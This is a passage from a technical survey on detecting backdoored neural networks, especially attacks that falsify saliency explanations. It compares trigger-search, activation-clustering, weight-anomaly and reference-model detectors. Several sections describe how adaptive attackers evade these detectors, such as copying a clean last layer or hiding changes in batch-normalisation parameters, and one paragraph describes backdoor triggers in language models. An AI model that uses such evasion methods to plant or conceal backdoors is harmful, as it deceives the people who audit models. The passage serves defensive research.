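Choosing $r$ is difficult because false maps, unlike a classifier's classes, have no fixed list. Even a coarse map of 7 × 7 cells, each either highlighted or not, can take $2^{49}$ forms, or about 560 trillion. Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, on one face recogniser with 1,283 classes. At that speed, testing every coarse map would take about 260 million years.

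An examiner could test a few likely maps, such as a highlighted border, a highlighted corner or a blank map. This might expose the attacks that move the map to the border. But the attacks that hide the most important pixels have no single target map, since those pixels are in different places in each image.

The examiner could instead search for any small change that moves the maps far from their original state. This needs no list, but it loses the comparison between classes that Neural Cleanse relies on. Neural Cleanse needs no clean reference model because most classes have no backdoor, so their patch sizes provide a baseline for the model. A search for any shift in the maps gives only one size for the whole model. Searching separately on the images of each class would give more sizes, but a trigger that works on all classes would make all of them small, leaving no outlier to detect.

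It is also unclear what size would be normal, because ordinary models have fragile explanations too. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) made tiny changes to images that greatly changed the explanations but not the predicted label. They did this on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, with several explanation methods and without manipulating the models.

They tailored each change to one image, whereas a trigger has to work on many. But a shared change can also mislead the explanations of a model that nobody has tampered with. In *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024) found single perturbations that, when added to many different images, both fool the classifier and mislead its explanation. These perturbations change the class, so they are not exactly what an examiner would be looking for, but they make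 it less likely that only manipulated models react to a shared change.

An examiner could establish a baseline by training several ordinary models for the same task and measuring how large a change is needed to alter their maps. However, a user who can train such models often has little need for the supplier's model.

Simple gradients also make the patch harder to find. The gradient of a ReLU network changes only when a unit switches on or off, so small changes to the patch usually leave the explanation map exactly as it was, and a search that relies on small improvements stalls. The examiner would have to replace the ReLU units with smooth approximations or search for patches without using gradients. Grad-CAM causes less trouble because its maps also depend on the activations, which change gradually.

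### Dual and explanation-preserving attacks

Neural Cleanse should have a better chance of detecting attacks that change the predicted class as well as the explanation. If a trigger makes the model assign every image to class $t$, the smallest patch that does so cannot be larger than the trigger, whatever happens to the explanation. In experiments by Noppel and colleagues, the trigger sits in one corner of the image, which is the kind of local pattern that Neural Cleanse looks for.

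However, there seems to be no published test of trigger search on either type of attack, and the bound guarantees only that a small patch exists, not that the search will find it. An explanation-preserving attack on a gradient method trains the model so that the trigger's pixels have small gradients when the trigger is present. Neural Cleanse follows gradients, so this training could make the patch harder to find, even though the gradient must be large somewhere between the clean image and the triggered one. A dual attack doesn't need to hide the trigger's influence this way, but it could highlight any part of the image, and nobody seems to have measured whether this affects the search.

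One could test this fairly easily by training prediction-only, dual and explanation-preserving backdoors with the same trigger and target class, then comparing their anomaly indices. Any difference would come from the part of the training that concerns explanations.

### Newer methods and the attacks they miss

Until someone runs such a test, the results on prediction-only attacks roughly indicate how well trigger search could work against attacks that force a class. Later methods deal with triggers that do not fit into a small patch, such as a change of style or a slight warp, which alters almost every pixel. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, therefore moved the search from the pixels to the activations inside the network. They had observed that triggered images produce similar values in certain neurons, whatever else the images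 show. Their method, FeatureRE, searches for such neurons and an image transformation that activates them. They report an average detection accuracy of 93%.

Unicorn extends the search to other ways of representing an image. BTI-DBF separates the activations that support correct predictions from those that lead to wrong ones, so it does not have to search the classes one by one. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds noise to the model's weights, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. In a backdoored model, many of these errors fall into the target class, while in a clean model they are spread more evenly across classes.

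Xu and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10. For each kind of attack, they trained 20 models on each of three architectures. The table sums their results across architectures to show how many of the 60 models each method flagged. The BTI-DBF column shows their improved version, which they made because the original flagged only 5 of 20 models with patch triggers.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | Unicorn | BTI-DBF, improved | BAN |
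|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Small patch | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Translucent image | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Warping | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| Different for each image | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| Reduced colour range | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |

Neural Cleanse is still very good at finding triggers that are patches or translucent images, and it raised no false alarms, but it missed every model whose trigger differs from image to image. FeatureRE and Unicorn found more of the difficult triggers but were worse than Neural Cleanse with simple patches, and Unicorn wrongly flagged a third of the clean models. BAN did best overall, though its inventors made the comparison.

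An attacker can also limit which images the trigger affects. If it works only on stop signs, for example, no small patch will make the model assign all the other signs to the target class. In the comparison by Popovic and colleagues, Neural Cleanse detected between 0% and 33% of such models. Wang and colleagues had anticipated this problem and proposed searching each pair of source and target classes separately. This worked for one backdoor in a digit classifier, but the number of searches grows with the square of the number of classes. Xu and colleagues tested an attack that both limits which images the trigger affects and varies the trigger between images. Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and Unicorn flagged none of 20 models, while the improved BTI-DBF and BAN flagged all of them.

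Popovic and colleagues' own method, DeBackdoor, needs only the model's outputs. The user chooses a general type of trigger, such as a patch, a filter or a warp. DeBackdoor then tries many variants, keeps those that send more images to the target class, and occasionally accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. It flags the model if any variant's success score exceeds 95%. For filter triggers that force one class, it detected 96% to 100% of the backdoored models. It does not compare classes with each other, so it can also find backdoors in models where many classes have one.

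The newer methods also look for wrong predictions, so they help little with prediction-preserving attacks. Popovic and colleagues assume that every backdoored model has a trigger with a high attack success rate, which they call "a core principle of all backdoor attacks". The bird and X-ray models are counterexamples, since their triggers have no target class. DeBackdoor could try the Nashville filter on such a model and still find nothing, because the filter doesn't shift predictions toward any particular class. Its method of searching through filters might be useful for the explanation version of the search, but the missing baseline would still be a problem.

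Published detection rates are probably too optimistic, even for prediction-only attacks. In *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published from 2018 to 2025. About 73% of the defences were tested only on the small images of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used the full 1,000-class ImageNet collection. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker. Only about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run, which matters for methods that search class by class.

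Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks, all aimed at predictions. Defences that succeeded on MNIST often failed on ImageNet, where only Metasift both suppressed the backdoors and kept the models accurate. Metasift works on the training data before training begins, so it can't help someone who receives a finished model.

In a separate test on MNIST and CIFAR-100, the reviewers ran Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN on sets of ten backdoored models. Four of the reviewers had also developed BAN. The three methods detected successful classic patch backdoors on different architectures, but missed successful backdoors made with Narcissus, an attack that poisons training images without changing their labels.

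## Looking for anomalies in neuron activations

Trigger search looks for a change to the input that forces a prediction. Other defences look inside the network for a group of inputs that it processes differently from the rest of their class. They don't require a wrong prediction, so they might also find a trigger that changes only the explanation. Noppel cites one such detector for neuron activations, Activation Clustering.

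### Activation Clustering

Suppose an attacker photographs stop signs with a sticker on them, labels the pictures "speed limit" and adds them to a training set. A network trained on this data will put both real speed limit signs and stickered stop signs in the class "speed limit", but for different reasons. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for this difference in four steps:

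1. Train the network on the untrusted data, run all the training images through it, and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the class scores.
2. Sort the images by the class that the network predicts, and treat each class separately.
3. Reduce the activations to about ten numbers per image. Chen and colleagues use independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in the data.
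4. Split the images of each class into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres and assigns each image to the nearer one.

K-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the user still has to judge whether the split indicates poisoning. Comparing the clusters' sizes takes the least computation. When attackers had poisoned 15% of a class, one cluster contained about 15% of the images, while clean classes usually split more evenly. Size is not always a reliable sign, because two clean classes split 30/70 and a class of warning signs with 30% poisoned images split 29/71.

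Another way to tell whether a class is poisoned is to compute its silhouette score, which is high when images lie much closer to their own cluster than to the other one. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, because clean classes scored 0.07 to 0.11 in their experiments and poisoned classes scored 0.09 to 0.33.

They prefer a third test, exclusionary reclassification. The user trains a new network without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify the removed images. It will recognise most stickered stop signs as stop signs, which contradicts their labels, but it will still recognise real speed limit signs.

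With 10% of the data poisoned, Chen and colleagues put 99.97% of handwritten digits in the right group by clustering neuron activations, compared with 58.6% by clustering raw pixels. Their method made no errors on traffic signs or film reviews.

### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each image a score instead of splitting the class in two. Let $R(x_i)$ be the activations of image $x_i$ in a late layer, $\bar R$ their average over all $n$ training images with the same label, and $v$ the direction of length 1 along which these activations vary most. The score is

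$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2,\qquad \bar R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}R(x_j)$$

Suppose that 90 clean images have the value 0 along $v$ and 10 triggered images have the value 10. The average is 1, so each clean image scores 1 and each triggered image scores 81. The user removes the highest-scoring images and retrains the network. The number removed is 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned images the user thinks possible. The method removes images from every class, including clean ones, so it filters training data but does not determine whether somebody has manipulated a model.

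Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images that carried a small mark as the trigger. In most cases, the filter removed all or nearly all of them. In one of the worst cases, 57 of 250 remained, but the trigger's success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining.

They also proved a condition under which the scores separate the two groups. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of triggered images, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ the average activations of clean and triggered images, and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. The method works if

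$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Some threshold then misplaces less than a share $\varepsilon$ of each group. If 5% of the images are triggered, the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart. Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest possible constant, so a smaller distance may be enough in practice. Still, a trigger that barely changes the activations has a good chance of going undetected.

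Both methods need the labelled training data, including the triggered images, and access to the network's activations. Neither needs a separate set of trusted images. The methods suit someone who trains a model on data from a stranger, the situation both groups of researchers had in mind, but not someone who buys a finished model and has never seen the trigger.

### Would a falsified explanation stand out?

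These methods could plausibly work on falsified explanations, since a trigger that changes a ReLU network's gradient explanation also changes its activations. But the reasons the inventors give for their methods' success depend on the poisoned images having wrong labels. Chen and colleagues think that a stickered stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign stands out because its activations still resemble those of other stop signs, which the network has to distinguish from speed limit signs. Training does not require it to separate different kinds of image within one class in the same way. To illustrate this, they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and added poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s. The poisoned digits formed a distinct group, but the 7s, 8s and 9s were much less well separated from one another. Tran and colleagues likewise attribute the strong signal in the activations to the backdoor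 changing the label.

In a prediction-preserving attack, a photograph of a sparrow keeps the label "sparrow" when the trigger is added. Training still pushes the network to distinguish triggered sparrows from other sparrows, because it penalises the network for producing the true saliency map when the trigger is present. But this difference need not appear in the last hidden layer, which in ResNet50 and DenseNet121 contains the average of each activation map. An attacker could in principle move the saliency map's highlight from the bird to the border without changing these averages.

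Exclusionary reclassification would also fail here. A new network trained without the triggered sparrows would probably still classify them as sparrows, so the cluster would pass as legitimate.

Activation-based defences can fail when the trigger has a weaker link to the label, as some prediction-only attacks show. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tests Spectral Signatures on poisoned images whose activations lie close to those of the target class. The researchers told the method which class to search and let it flag 135 images, though only 100 were poisoned. It found none of them in most tests, and almost half in the best one. In *Stealthy Targeted Backdoor Attacks against Image Captioning* (2024), the trigger makes a model call a dog a cat in its caption. Neither Spectral Signatures nor Activation Clustering could clearly distinguish the triggered images. The paper attributes the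 Spectral Signatures result to its assumption that the backdoor and the target label are strongly related.

### The test on falsified explanations

Fang and Choromanska tested Activation Clustering on 24 of their bird and X-ray models. For each model, they randomly chose 320 validation images and recorded the activations of the last hidden layer for each image with and without the trigger. They reduced these activations to two principal components, the two directions along which the activations vary most. They then split the 640 images into two clusters and calculated the misclustering rate, the share of images placed in the wrong cluster. A random split would give about 50%.

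The table shows how many models fell into each of their three bands.

| Explanation method under attack | Below 5% | 5% to 30% | Above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Simple gradients | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| VisualBackProp | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| All three at once | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 13 |

Fang and Choromanska conclude that the clean and triggered images "can hardly be separated" in most cases and that the method is inefficient against their attacks. The first claim is true of 13 of the 24 models, a narrow majority, but it describes the attacks on Grad-CAM poorly. Clustering separated the images at least partly in all six models that targeted Grad-CAM alone and in five of the six that targeted all three methods. For the X-ray network, all four of these models had fewer than 32 of the 640 images in the wrong cluster.

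The attacks on simple gradients and VisualBackProp seem to leave much less of a trace in this layer. VisualBackProp does not use the last hidden layer, as Fang and Choromanska point out when they discuss a different defence. This may explain the result better than a difference in attack strength. Although the attacks on simple gradients had the lowest success rates, those on VisualBackProp succeeded about as often as those on Grad-CAM, and their images overlapped too.

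The table has no row for the original networks. This matters because a photo filter or a Moiré pattern would change the activations of an unmanipulated network too. The trigger alone probably does not explain the result, because all eight X-ray models had the same Moiré pattern, but the images were clearly separable in four of them and largely mixed in the other four. The manipulation must have contributed something, but it is hard to know how much without results from the original networks.

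### What a defender could have found

The test also differs from the method that Chen and colleagues designed, which clusters each class separately. A random sample of 320 images from 200 bird species contains fewer than two per species on average, so Fang and Choromanska must have clustered the species together. Differences between species can then obscure the trigger's effect in the two components. Chen and colleagues also kept ten components and found that independent component analysis worked better than principal component analysis. A test closer to their method might have separated more of the models.

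In other ways, the test was too generous to the defence. Fang and Choromanska had the triggered images and knew which ones they were. Nobody can calculate a misclustering rate without that knowledge. A defender would see only two clusters and have to decide whether they indicated an attack. Comparing the clusters' sizes would not help, because half the images had the trigger and a clean class also splits evenly. Exclusionary reclassification would not help either, since the labels were correct.

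Fang and Choromanska do not report the silhouette score, and its threshold seems to depend on the network and the number of components. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) reports scores of 0.31 to 0.34 for all ten classes in a test with two components on a ResNet50 with a prediction-only backdoor. The threshold that Chen and colleagues suggest would have flagged every class, so a defender would need a clean model or clean data for comparison.

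Fang and Choromanska criticise Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for needing the infected training data. Noppel lists Spectral Signatures among the defences analysed but reports no result for it. Noppel's 320 pairs would not have been suitable, because the score identifies a minority. If 50 clean images have the value 0 along the main direction and 50 triggered images have the value 10, the average is 5 and every image scores 25, the squared distance from that average. A proper test would need a small share of triggered images.

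One way a defender might still obtain triggered images is by training the model on data that an attacker has poisoned. Hegde and colleagues showed that an attacker can falsify LIME explanations by adding examples to the training data, so the victim of such an attack would have the triggered images that both methods need. There seems to be no published test of either method on that attack.

The other way is to collect images while the model is in use. Noppel recommends regularly rechecking models on suspicious inputs gathered over time, because a dormant backdoor may be detectable only after somebody has triggered it. For example, a hospital could cluster the activations of its stored X-rays. If one cluster contained images with Moiré patterns, the hospital could compare the saliency maps of the same X-ray with and without the pattern. The cluster alone would not prove manipulation, since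 people also photograph screens for innocent reasons.

These defences do not help against a permanent manipulation, such as one that makes the saliency map highlight the picture frame for every image, because there is no triggered minority to separate from the rest. Spectral Signatures subtracts the average activation before it calculates the scores, so a manipulation that shifts the activations of all images by the same amount would leave every score unchanged.

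Dual and explanation-preserving attacks should be easier to detect if the defender has triggered images. Their triggers move images into the wrong class, as in the stop sign example, so the original reasoning applies. But again there seems to be no published test, and an attacker who controls the training can also train the activations to look normal. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way around their method, but they assumed an attacker who can only tamper with the data. Noppel describes an explanation-preserving attack by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov that already penalises the activation maps of the network's penultimate layer, though it does so to evade a detector that uses saliency maps. Fang and Choromanska did not train their models to evade clustering, so an adaptive attacker would probably leave fewer models in the lowest band.

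### Newer methods

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes a refinement of Spectral Signatures for weak signals, which estimates the average and spread of the activations in a way that outliers hardly affect. This might help detect explanation attacks, which probably produce weaker signals than forced predictions do. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the original method to models that process program code. In that setting, every attack configuration reached a 100% success rate, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

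*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for language models that may reduce the need for triggered inputs. It scores groups of prompts for signs of hidden behaviour. In one example, the backdoor responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter, and the researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. The anomaly score for prompts that nearly met the trigger condition, such as those that mentioned Harry Potter without the obsessive tone, rose into the top 5% within a few dozen steps of training the backdoor, before the backdoor worked reliably. When the attacker also trained the model to evade the method, the backdoor became difficult to learn. If something similar worked for images, an examiner could try common photo filters without guessing the exact one.

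The active-paths method by Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, is closer to the subject because it clusters explanations. For any given input, some units of a ReLU network output zero and drop out of the calculation. The remaining chains of weights from the input features to the output are the active paths, and they make the network behave like a linear function for that input. The contribution of feature $j$ to prediction $i$ is then

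$$\phi_{ij}=\beta_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the feature's value and $\beta_{ij}$ is the gradient of the output, before its final activation function, with respect to that feature. This is itself a feature attribution, the gradient multiplied by the input.

Høyheim and colleagues calculate the contributions for all inputs, reduce their dimensions and group them with a density-based clustering algorithm. They treat the largest cluster as normal behaviour and check which features contribute differently in the others. An analyst then checks the inputs in an unusual cluster for suspicious patterns, such as a repeated value.

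They tested this on a network that classifies records of computer traffic as benign or malicious from 121 features. The trigger was a value of 66 for one feature, the maximum "time to live" of the data packets, which otherwise ranged from 62 to 64. They planted it in 1% of the records and relabelled the malicious ones as benign. With the trigger, the network's accuracy on malicious traffic fell from 91.3% to 5.2%.

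Among the records the network classified as benign, the method found a suspicious cluster of 3,233, all with the value 66 for the same feature. Only three triggered records fell in the other cluster. Høyheim and colleagues then zeroed the weights connecting this feature to the first hidden layer along paths common in the suspicious cluster. This restored accuracy on triggered malicious traffic to 90.9% without retraining.

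A trigger made of two features was harder to isolate. The suspicious cluster contained 3,143 of the triggered records, but the other 430 (12%) ended up among the normal ones. Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that they planted the backdoors themselves and used only one synthetic dataset. The method also needs data that contain the trigger, and it cannot distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or an ordinary correlation.

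They tested only backdoors that change predictions, and nobody seems to have tried the method on an explanation-aware attack. An explanation-preserving attack on a gradient method would probably escape this kind of clustering, because it makes the contributions of triggered inputs look normal. A prediction-preserving attack on simple gradients should be easier to find, because it changes the gradients used to calculate the contributions. An attack on Grad-CAM might go unnoticed, since Heo and colleagues changed Grad-CAM maps in ResNet50 without fooling simple gradients for any image.

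The credit card model by Fang and Choromanska would be a good test case because it is a small network that works on tabular data. The triggered customers might form their own cluster, and an analyst who looked at their records would notice that education and marital status were always "unknown". But the feature whose contribution changed most could well be sex, which is not part of the trigger. The method would automatically remove that feature's weights, which would damage the model's use of a legitimate input and might leave the trigger in place.

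## Looking for anomalies in the weights

Methods that examine activations need inputs with the trigger, which the buyer of a finished model rarely has. But anyone who downloads a model receives its weights. A detector can check these weights for unusual values or use a classifier trained on many clean and manipulated models. It can also compare the suspect model with a reference model from a trusted source.

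### Two works on weight anomalies

Noppel and Wressnegger cite two works as examples of detectors that find anomalies in weight distributions, but neither is a general test of how a model's weights are distributed.

*Detection of Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks via Cost of Sample Classification* (Gao, Chen and Zhang, 2019) deals with attacks that add neurons to a network to carry the backdoor. Gao, Chen and Zhang found that these neurons have abnormal parameters. They locate them in a suspect model by analysing how the cost of classifying a small set of clean examples spreads across the network's neurons. Most attacks on explanations only change the values of existing weights, so there are no extra neurons to find. The Grad-CAM attack by Viering and colleagues does add an activation map, but it cancels the map's effect on the class scores, so an analysis based on classification cost might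 miss it.

The other work, Wu and Wang's *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021), presents a method for repairing models. It slightly changes each neuron's weights and bias to cause errors on clean images, much as the detector BAN does. Under changes of the same size, backdoored networks made more errors than a clean network, and most of these errors were predictions of the target class. Wu and Wang attribute this to neurons that respond to the trigger but are almost inactive on clean images, and that can be activated without the trigger by increasing their weights. Removing the most sensitive neurons, using 500 clean images, reduced the average attack success rate from 97.6% to 1.2%.

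Wu and Wang measure how predictions react to changes in the weights, and don't check whether the weights themselves look unusual. Their search would probably miss an attack that preserves predictions, because activating the neurons that respond to its trigger would change the saliency map but need not cause errors, and the attack has no target class towards which errors would be biased.

### A detector that reads only the last layer

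Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, do look for unusual weights. Their detector, DFBScanner, needs no images and never runs the model. It reads only the last layer, which turns an image's features $f(x)$ into a score for each class $i$ using a weight vector $w_i$ and a bias $b_i$:

$$z_i=w_i\cdot f(x)+b_i$$

Suppose a trigger changes the features by $\delta$. To make the model choose the target class $t$ by a margin $\Delta$, the attacker needs the following to hold for every other class $j$:

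$$(w_t-w_j)\cdot f(x)+(w_t-w_j)\cdot\delta+(b_t-b_j)\ge\Delta$$

For an image from another class, the first term is negative, so the other two must outweigh it. Training the backdoor therefore tends to enlarge the target class's weights in the direction of $\delta$ or to raise its bias. The trace varies between models. In one backdoored ResNet-18, the target class had unremarkable average weights but the largest bias.

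Because no single measure is reliable, Yu and colleagues combine many:

1. They define 62 indicators for each class, including its average weight, the length of its weight vector, its bias and how much its weight vector differs in direction from those of other classes. Many indicators express how far a class lies from the average of all classes.
2. Using 160 clean and 864 backdoored models, they choose the indicators that best distinguish the two groups.
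3. For a suspect model, they average the chosen indicators to get one anomaly score per class.
4. They compare this list of scores with the average list for clean models, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional. If the similarity is below a threshold, they flag the model and name the class with the highest score as the likely target.

In an invented example with four classes, the average clean scores are (0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4). A new clean model with scores of (0.45, 0.5, 0.45, 0.4) has a similarity of 0.997 to this average. A backdoored model with scores of (0.4, 0.5, 1.0, 0.4) has a similarity of only 0.943, and its third class is the suspected target.

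DFBScanner detected 97.17% of 1,200 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of 210 clean ones, taking about a millisecond per model. On the same models, Neural Cleanse detected 45.33% with 13.81% false alarms. DQ, an earlier method that uses only the average weight of each class, detected 64.08% with 11.43% false alarms. On the full collection of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, DFBScanner detected 97.22%, but its false-alarm rate rose to 4.19%.

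These results are for a version of DFBScanner with separate settings for each combination of dataset and network architecture, so the user needs example models of the same kind. Even then, it found only 66% of the backdoors in a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues think the anomaly spreads across the fully connected layers when a network ends with several of them.

An adaptive attacker can evade DFBScanner by copying the last layer from a clean model and training the backdoor into the earlier layers. Against this attack, DFBScanner detected only 11.7% of the backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. The evasion lowered accuracy by two to three percentage points and attack success by eight to nine points.

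Prediction-preserving attacks have no target class, so the inequality above does not apply to them. An attacker could freeze the last layer and falsify the explanation by changing only the earlier layers.

Retraining the whole network might still alter the last layer by accident, and DFBScanner might detect the change. DFBScanner does not depend on one class standing out, because it also flagged all 120 models in which every class was a target. But those backdoors forced wrong predictions, so this is weak evidence about attacks that don't.

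Some changes to the last layer would be hard to detect. As Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out, adding the same term to every class score can falsify a gradient explanation without changing any probability. If the attacker does this by adding the same vector to every $w_i$, the average weight of each class changes by the same amount, so the differences between classes on that indicator stay the same. Indicators based on the length or direction of the weight vectors could still change.

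Dual and explanation-preserving attacks force the model to predict a particular class, so they should leave the kind of trace that DFBScanner looks for, unless the attacker freezes the last layer. Nobody seems to have tested this, or to have published a test of any weight-based detector on prediction-preserving attacks.

### Classifiers trained on other models

A defender can also train a classifier on models labelled as clean or backdoored. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes two examples. MNTD classifies a model's responses to queries and does not read its weights. PEFTGuard inspects the small modules that developers add to a large model to fine-tune it with little compute. According to the survey, classifiers of this type depend heavily on how well their training examples cover the attacks they are later used to detect.

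There is no obvious reason to expect a classifier trained only on models with forced predictions to detect falsified explanations. The defender would also have to create models with falsified explanations, varying the explanation method, the false map and the trigger. This is possible because the attacks are published, but it could take a lot of computation, since two earlier classifiers of this type each needed more than 1,000 example models.

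### Comparing attacked models with their originals

Kadir and colleagues provide the closest evidence on explanation attacks. They compared 36 attacked models layer by layer with the originals, which were small ResNets trained on clean images. They produced the attacked models by fine-tuning the originals with a prediction-preserving, dual or explanation-preserving attack, varying the explanation method, the measure of explanation error and the random seed.

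The attacks worked well. In a typical prediction-preserving attack on Grad-CAM, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91% for ordinary images and 89% for triggered ones. The mean squared error between the original and attacked models' maps was 0.01 without the trigger and 0.33 with it.

Kadir and colleagues measured how similar the weights were with centred kernel alignment (CKA) and Spearman's rank correlation. They give no formula for either, so the definitions here are the usual ones. For linear CKA, let $X$ and $Y$ contain a layer's weights before and after the attack, with one row for each filter (a set of weights that produces one activation map). After subtracting the average of each column,

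$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1, and it is 1 if the filters relate to each other in the same way in both models, apart from overall scale.

The rank correlation sorts all $n$ weights of the layer by value in each model. If no two weights are equal and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of weight $i$, then

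$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed.

The results depended on batch normalisation, a type of layer that standardises the activations $z$ of each channel and then rescales and shifts them:

$$z_{\text{out}}=\gamma\,\frac{z-\hat\mu}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

The mean $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$ are running averages from training, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$. In networks with ordinary batch normalisation, the attacks changed the weights of all layers only slightly. The core weights (outside the normalisation layers) changed more with $\gamma$ and $\beta$ fixed, and most without batch normalisation. This pattern appeared in both similarity measures, and a second architecture, VGG13, also had larger changes without trainable batch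 normalisation.

Kadir and colleagues conclude that the batch normalisation parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$ learn part of the attack, so the core weights change less. They warn that "even a negligible change" in batch normalisation layers may host an attack, and they base their cleaning method on replacing these layers. A detector that looks for large changes may therefore miss attacks on the many modern image networks that use batch normalisation.

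An examiner could look for anomalies in the batch normalisation parameters, $\gamma$ and $\beta$. When an attacker fine-tuned only the core weights of a network with batch normalisation, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.3% to 11.5%, which any accuracy test would reveal. But in networks designed without batch normalisation or with fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$, attacks that force a particular class still succeeded on 86% to 100% of triggered images. An attacker who chooses the architecture can therefore do without these parameters.

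### Why this is not yet a detector

The comparison requires the original model. Someone who has it and expects an exact copy can check whether the two files are identical. The measures would be more useful when some change is legitimate, for example when a hospital hires a company to adapt a public model to its own X-rays. The hospital can download the public model, but it expects the weights to differ and needs to know whether the adaptation or an attack caused the difference.

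Kadir and colleagues did not compare their attacks with harmless fine-tuning, so their results cannot answer this. A hypothetical layer with five weights shows the problem:

| Version of the layer | Weights | Rank correlation with original | CKA with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| After an attack | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

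The attack swaps the first two values and the ordinary fine-tuning swaps the last two. Their effects on the explanation could be completely different, but they score the same on both measures, so no threshold could flag the attack without also flagging the ordinary fine-tuning.

The measures can also miss large changes. If the last weight of the original layer grew from 0.5 to 5, the order of the weights would stay the same, so the rank correlation would still be 1, although CKA would fall to about 0.55. Doubling all five weights would leave both measures at 1.

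Kadir and colleagues set no threshold and report no false-alarm rate. Researchers could estimate that rate by fine-tuning many copies of the same model on the same data for the same number of steps, half with an attack and half without. If the similarity scores of the two groups overlapped, the size of the weight change would be a poor signal of an attack. The location of the change might still help, for instance if attacks altered $\gamma$ and $\beta$ more than ordinary fine-tuning did.

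### Comparison with a pool of reference models

An examiner without the original model could train several reference models and measure how much clean models normally differ. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) propose this for a consumer protection authority in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*. The authority poses as a customer, asks a company to train a model on a given dataset with a given method, and checks whether the company has added a backdoor.

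They look for semantic backdoors, whose triggers are natural images unrelated to the task. One of their backdoored models, for example, classifies pictures of fruit and vegetables as horses. The authority first trains 14 clean and 14 backdoored models. It then runs the suspect model and the clean models on the same images and compares their raw class scores. For scores $z$ and $z'$, the distance on one image is

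$$d=1-\frac{z\cdot z'}{\|z\|\,\|z'\|}$$

In the version that worked best overall, the distance between two models is the standard deviation of these values across the images. The suspect model's score is its median distance from the clean models, and a high score indicates a backdoor. The authority chooses the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which is the share of backdoored models detected plus the share of clean models passed, minus 1. J is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

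With ordinary CIFAR-10 models and test images, J was 0.86, meaning the method classified 26 of 28 models correctly. J reached 1 when the authority requested adversarial training. The J of K-Arm, a trigger-search method like Neural Cleanse, never exceeded 0.36. In a harder test, some attackers trained their backdoored models to imitate a clean model's scores. The method's J then fell to 0.68 with 28 reference models and 0.72 with 180, even with images generated to expose backdoors.

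The method compares outputs because comparing weights directly would not work well with such a pool. Networks trained from different random starting points can learn the same feature in different neurons, so even two clean models may have very different weights. Kadir and colleagues avoided this problem because each attacked model started as a copy of its original.

Berta and colleagues warn that differences not caused by manipulation can trigger false alarms, for example if a company saves money by training for fewer rounds than agreed. They consider these false alarms acceptable because such shortcuts also harm customers. False alarms would be less acceptable in an investigation of falsified explanations, because an authority needs to distinguish deception from carelessness before accusing a company.

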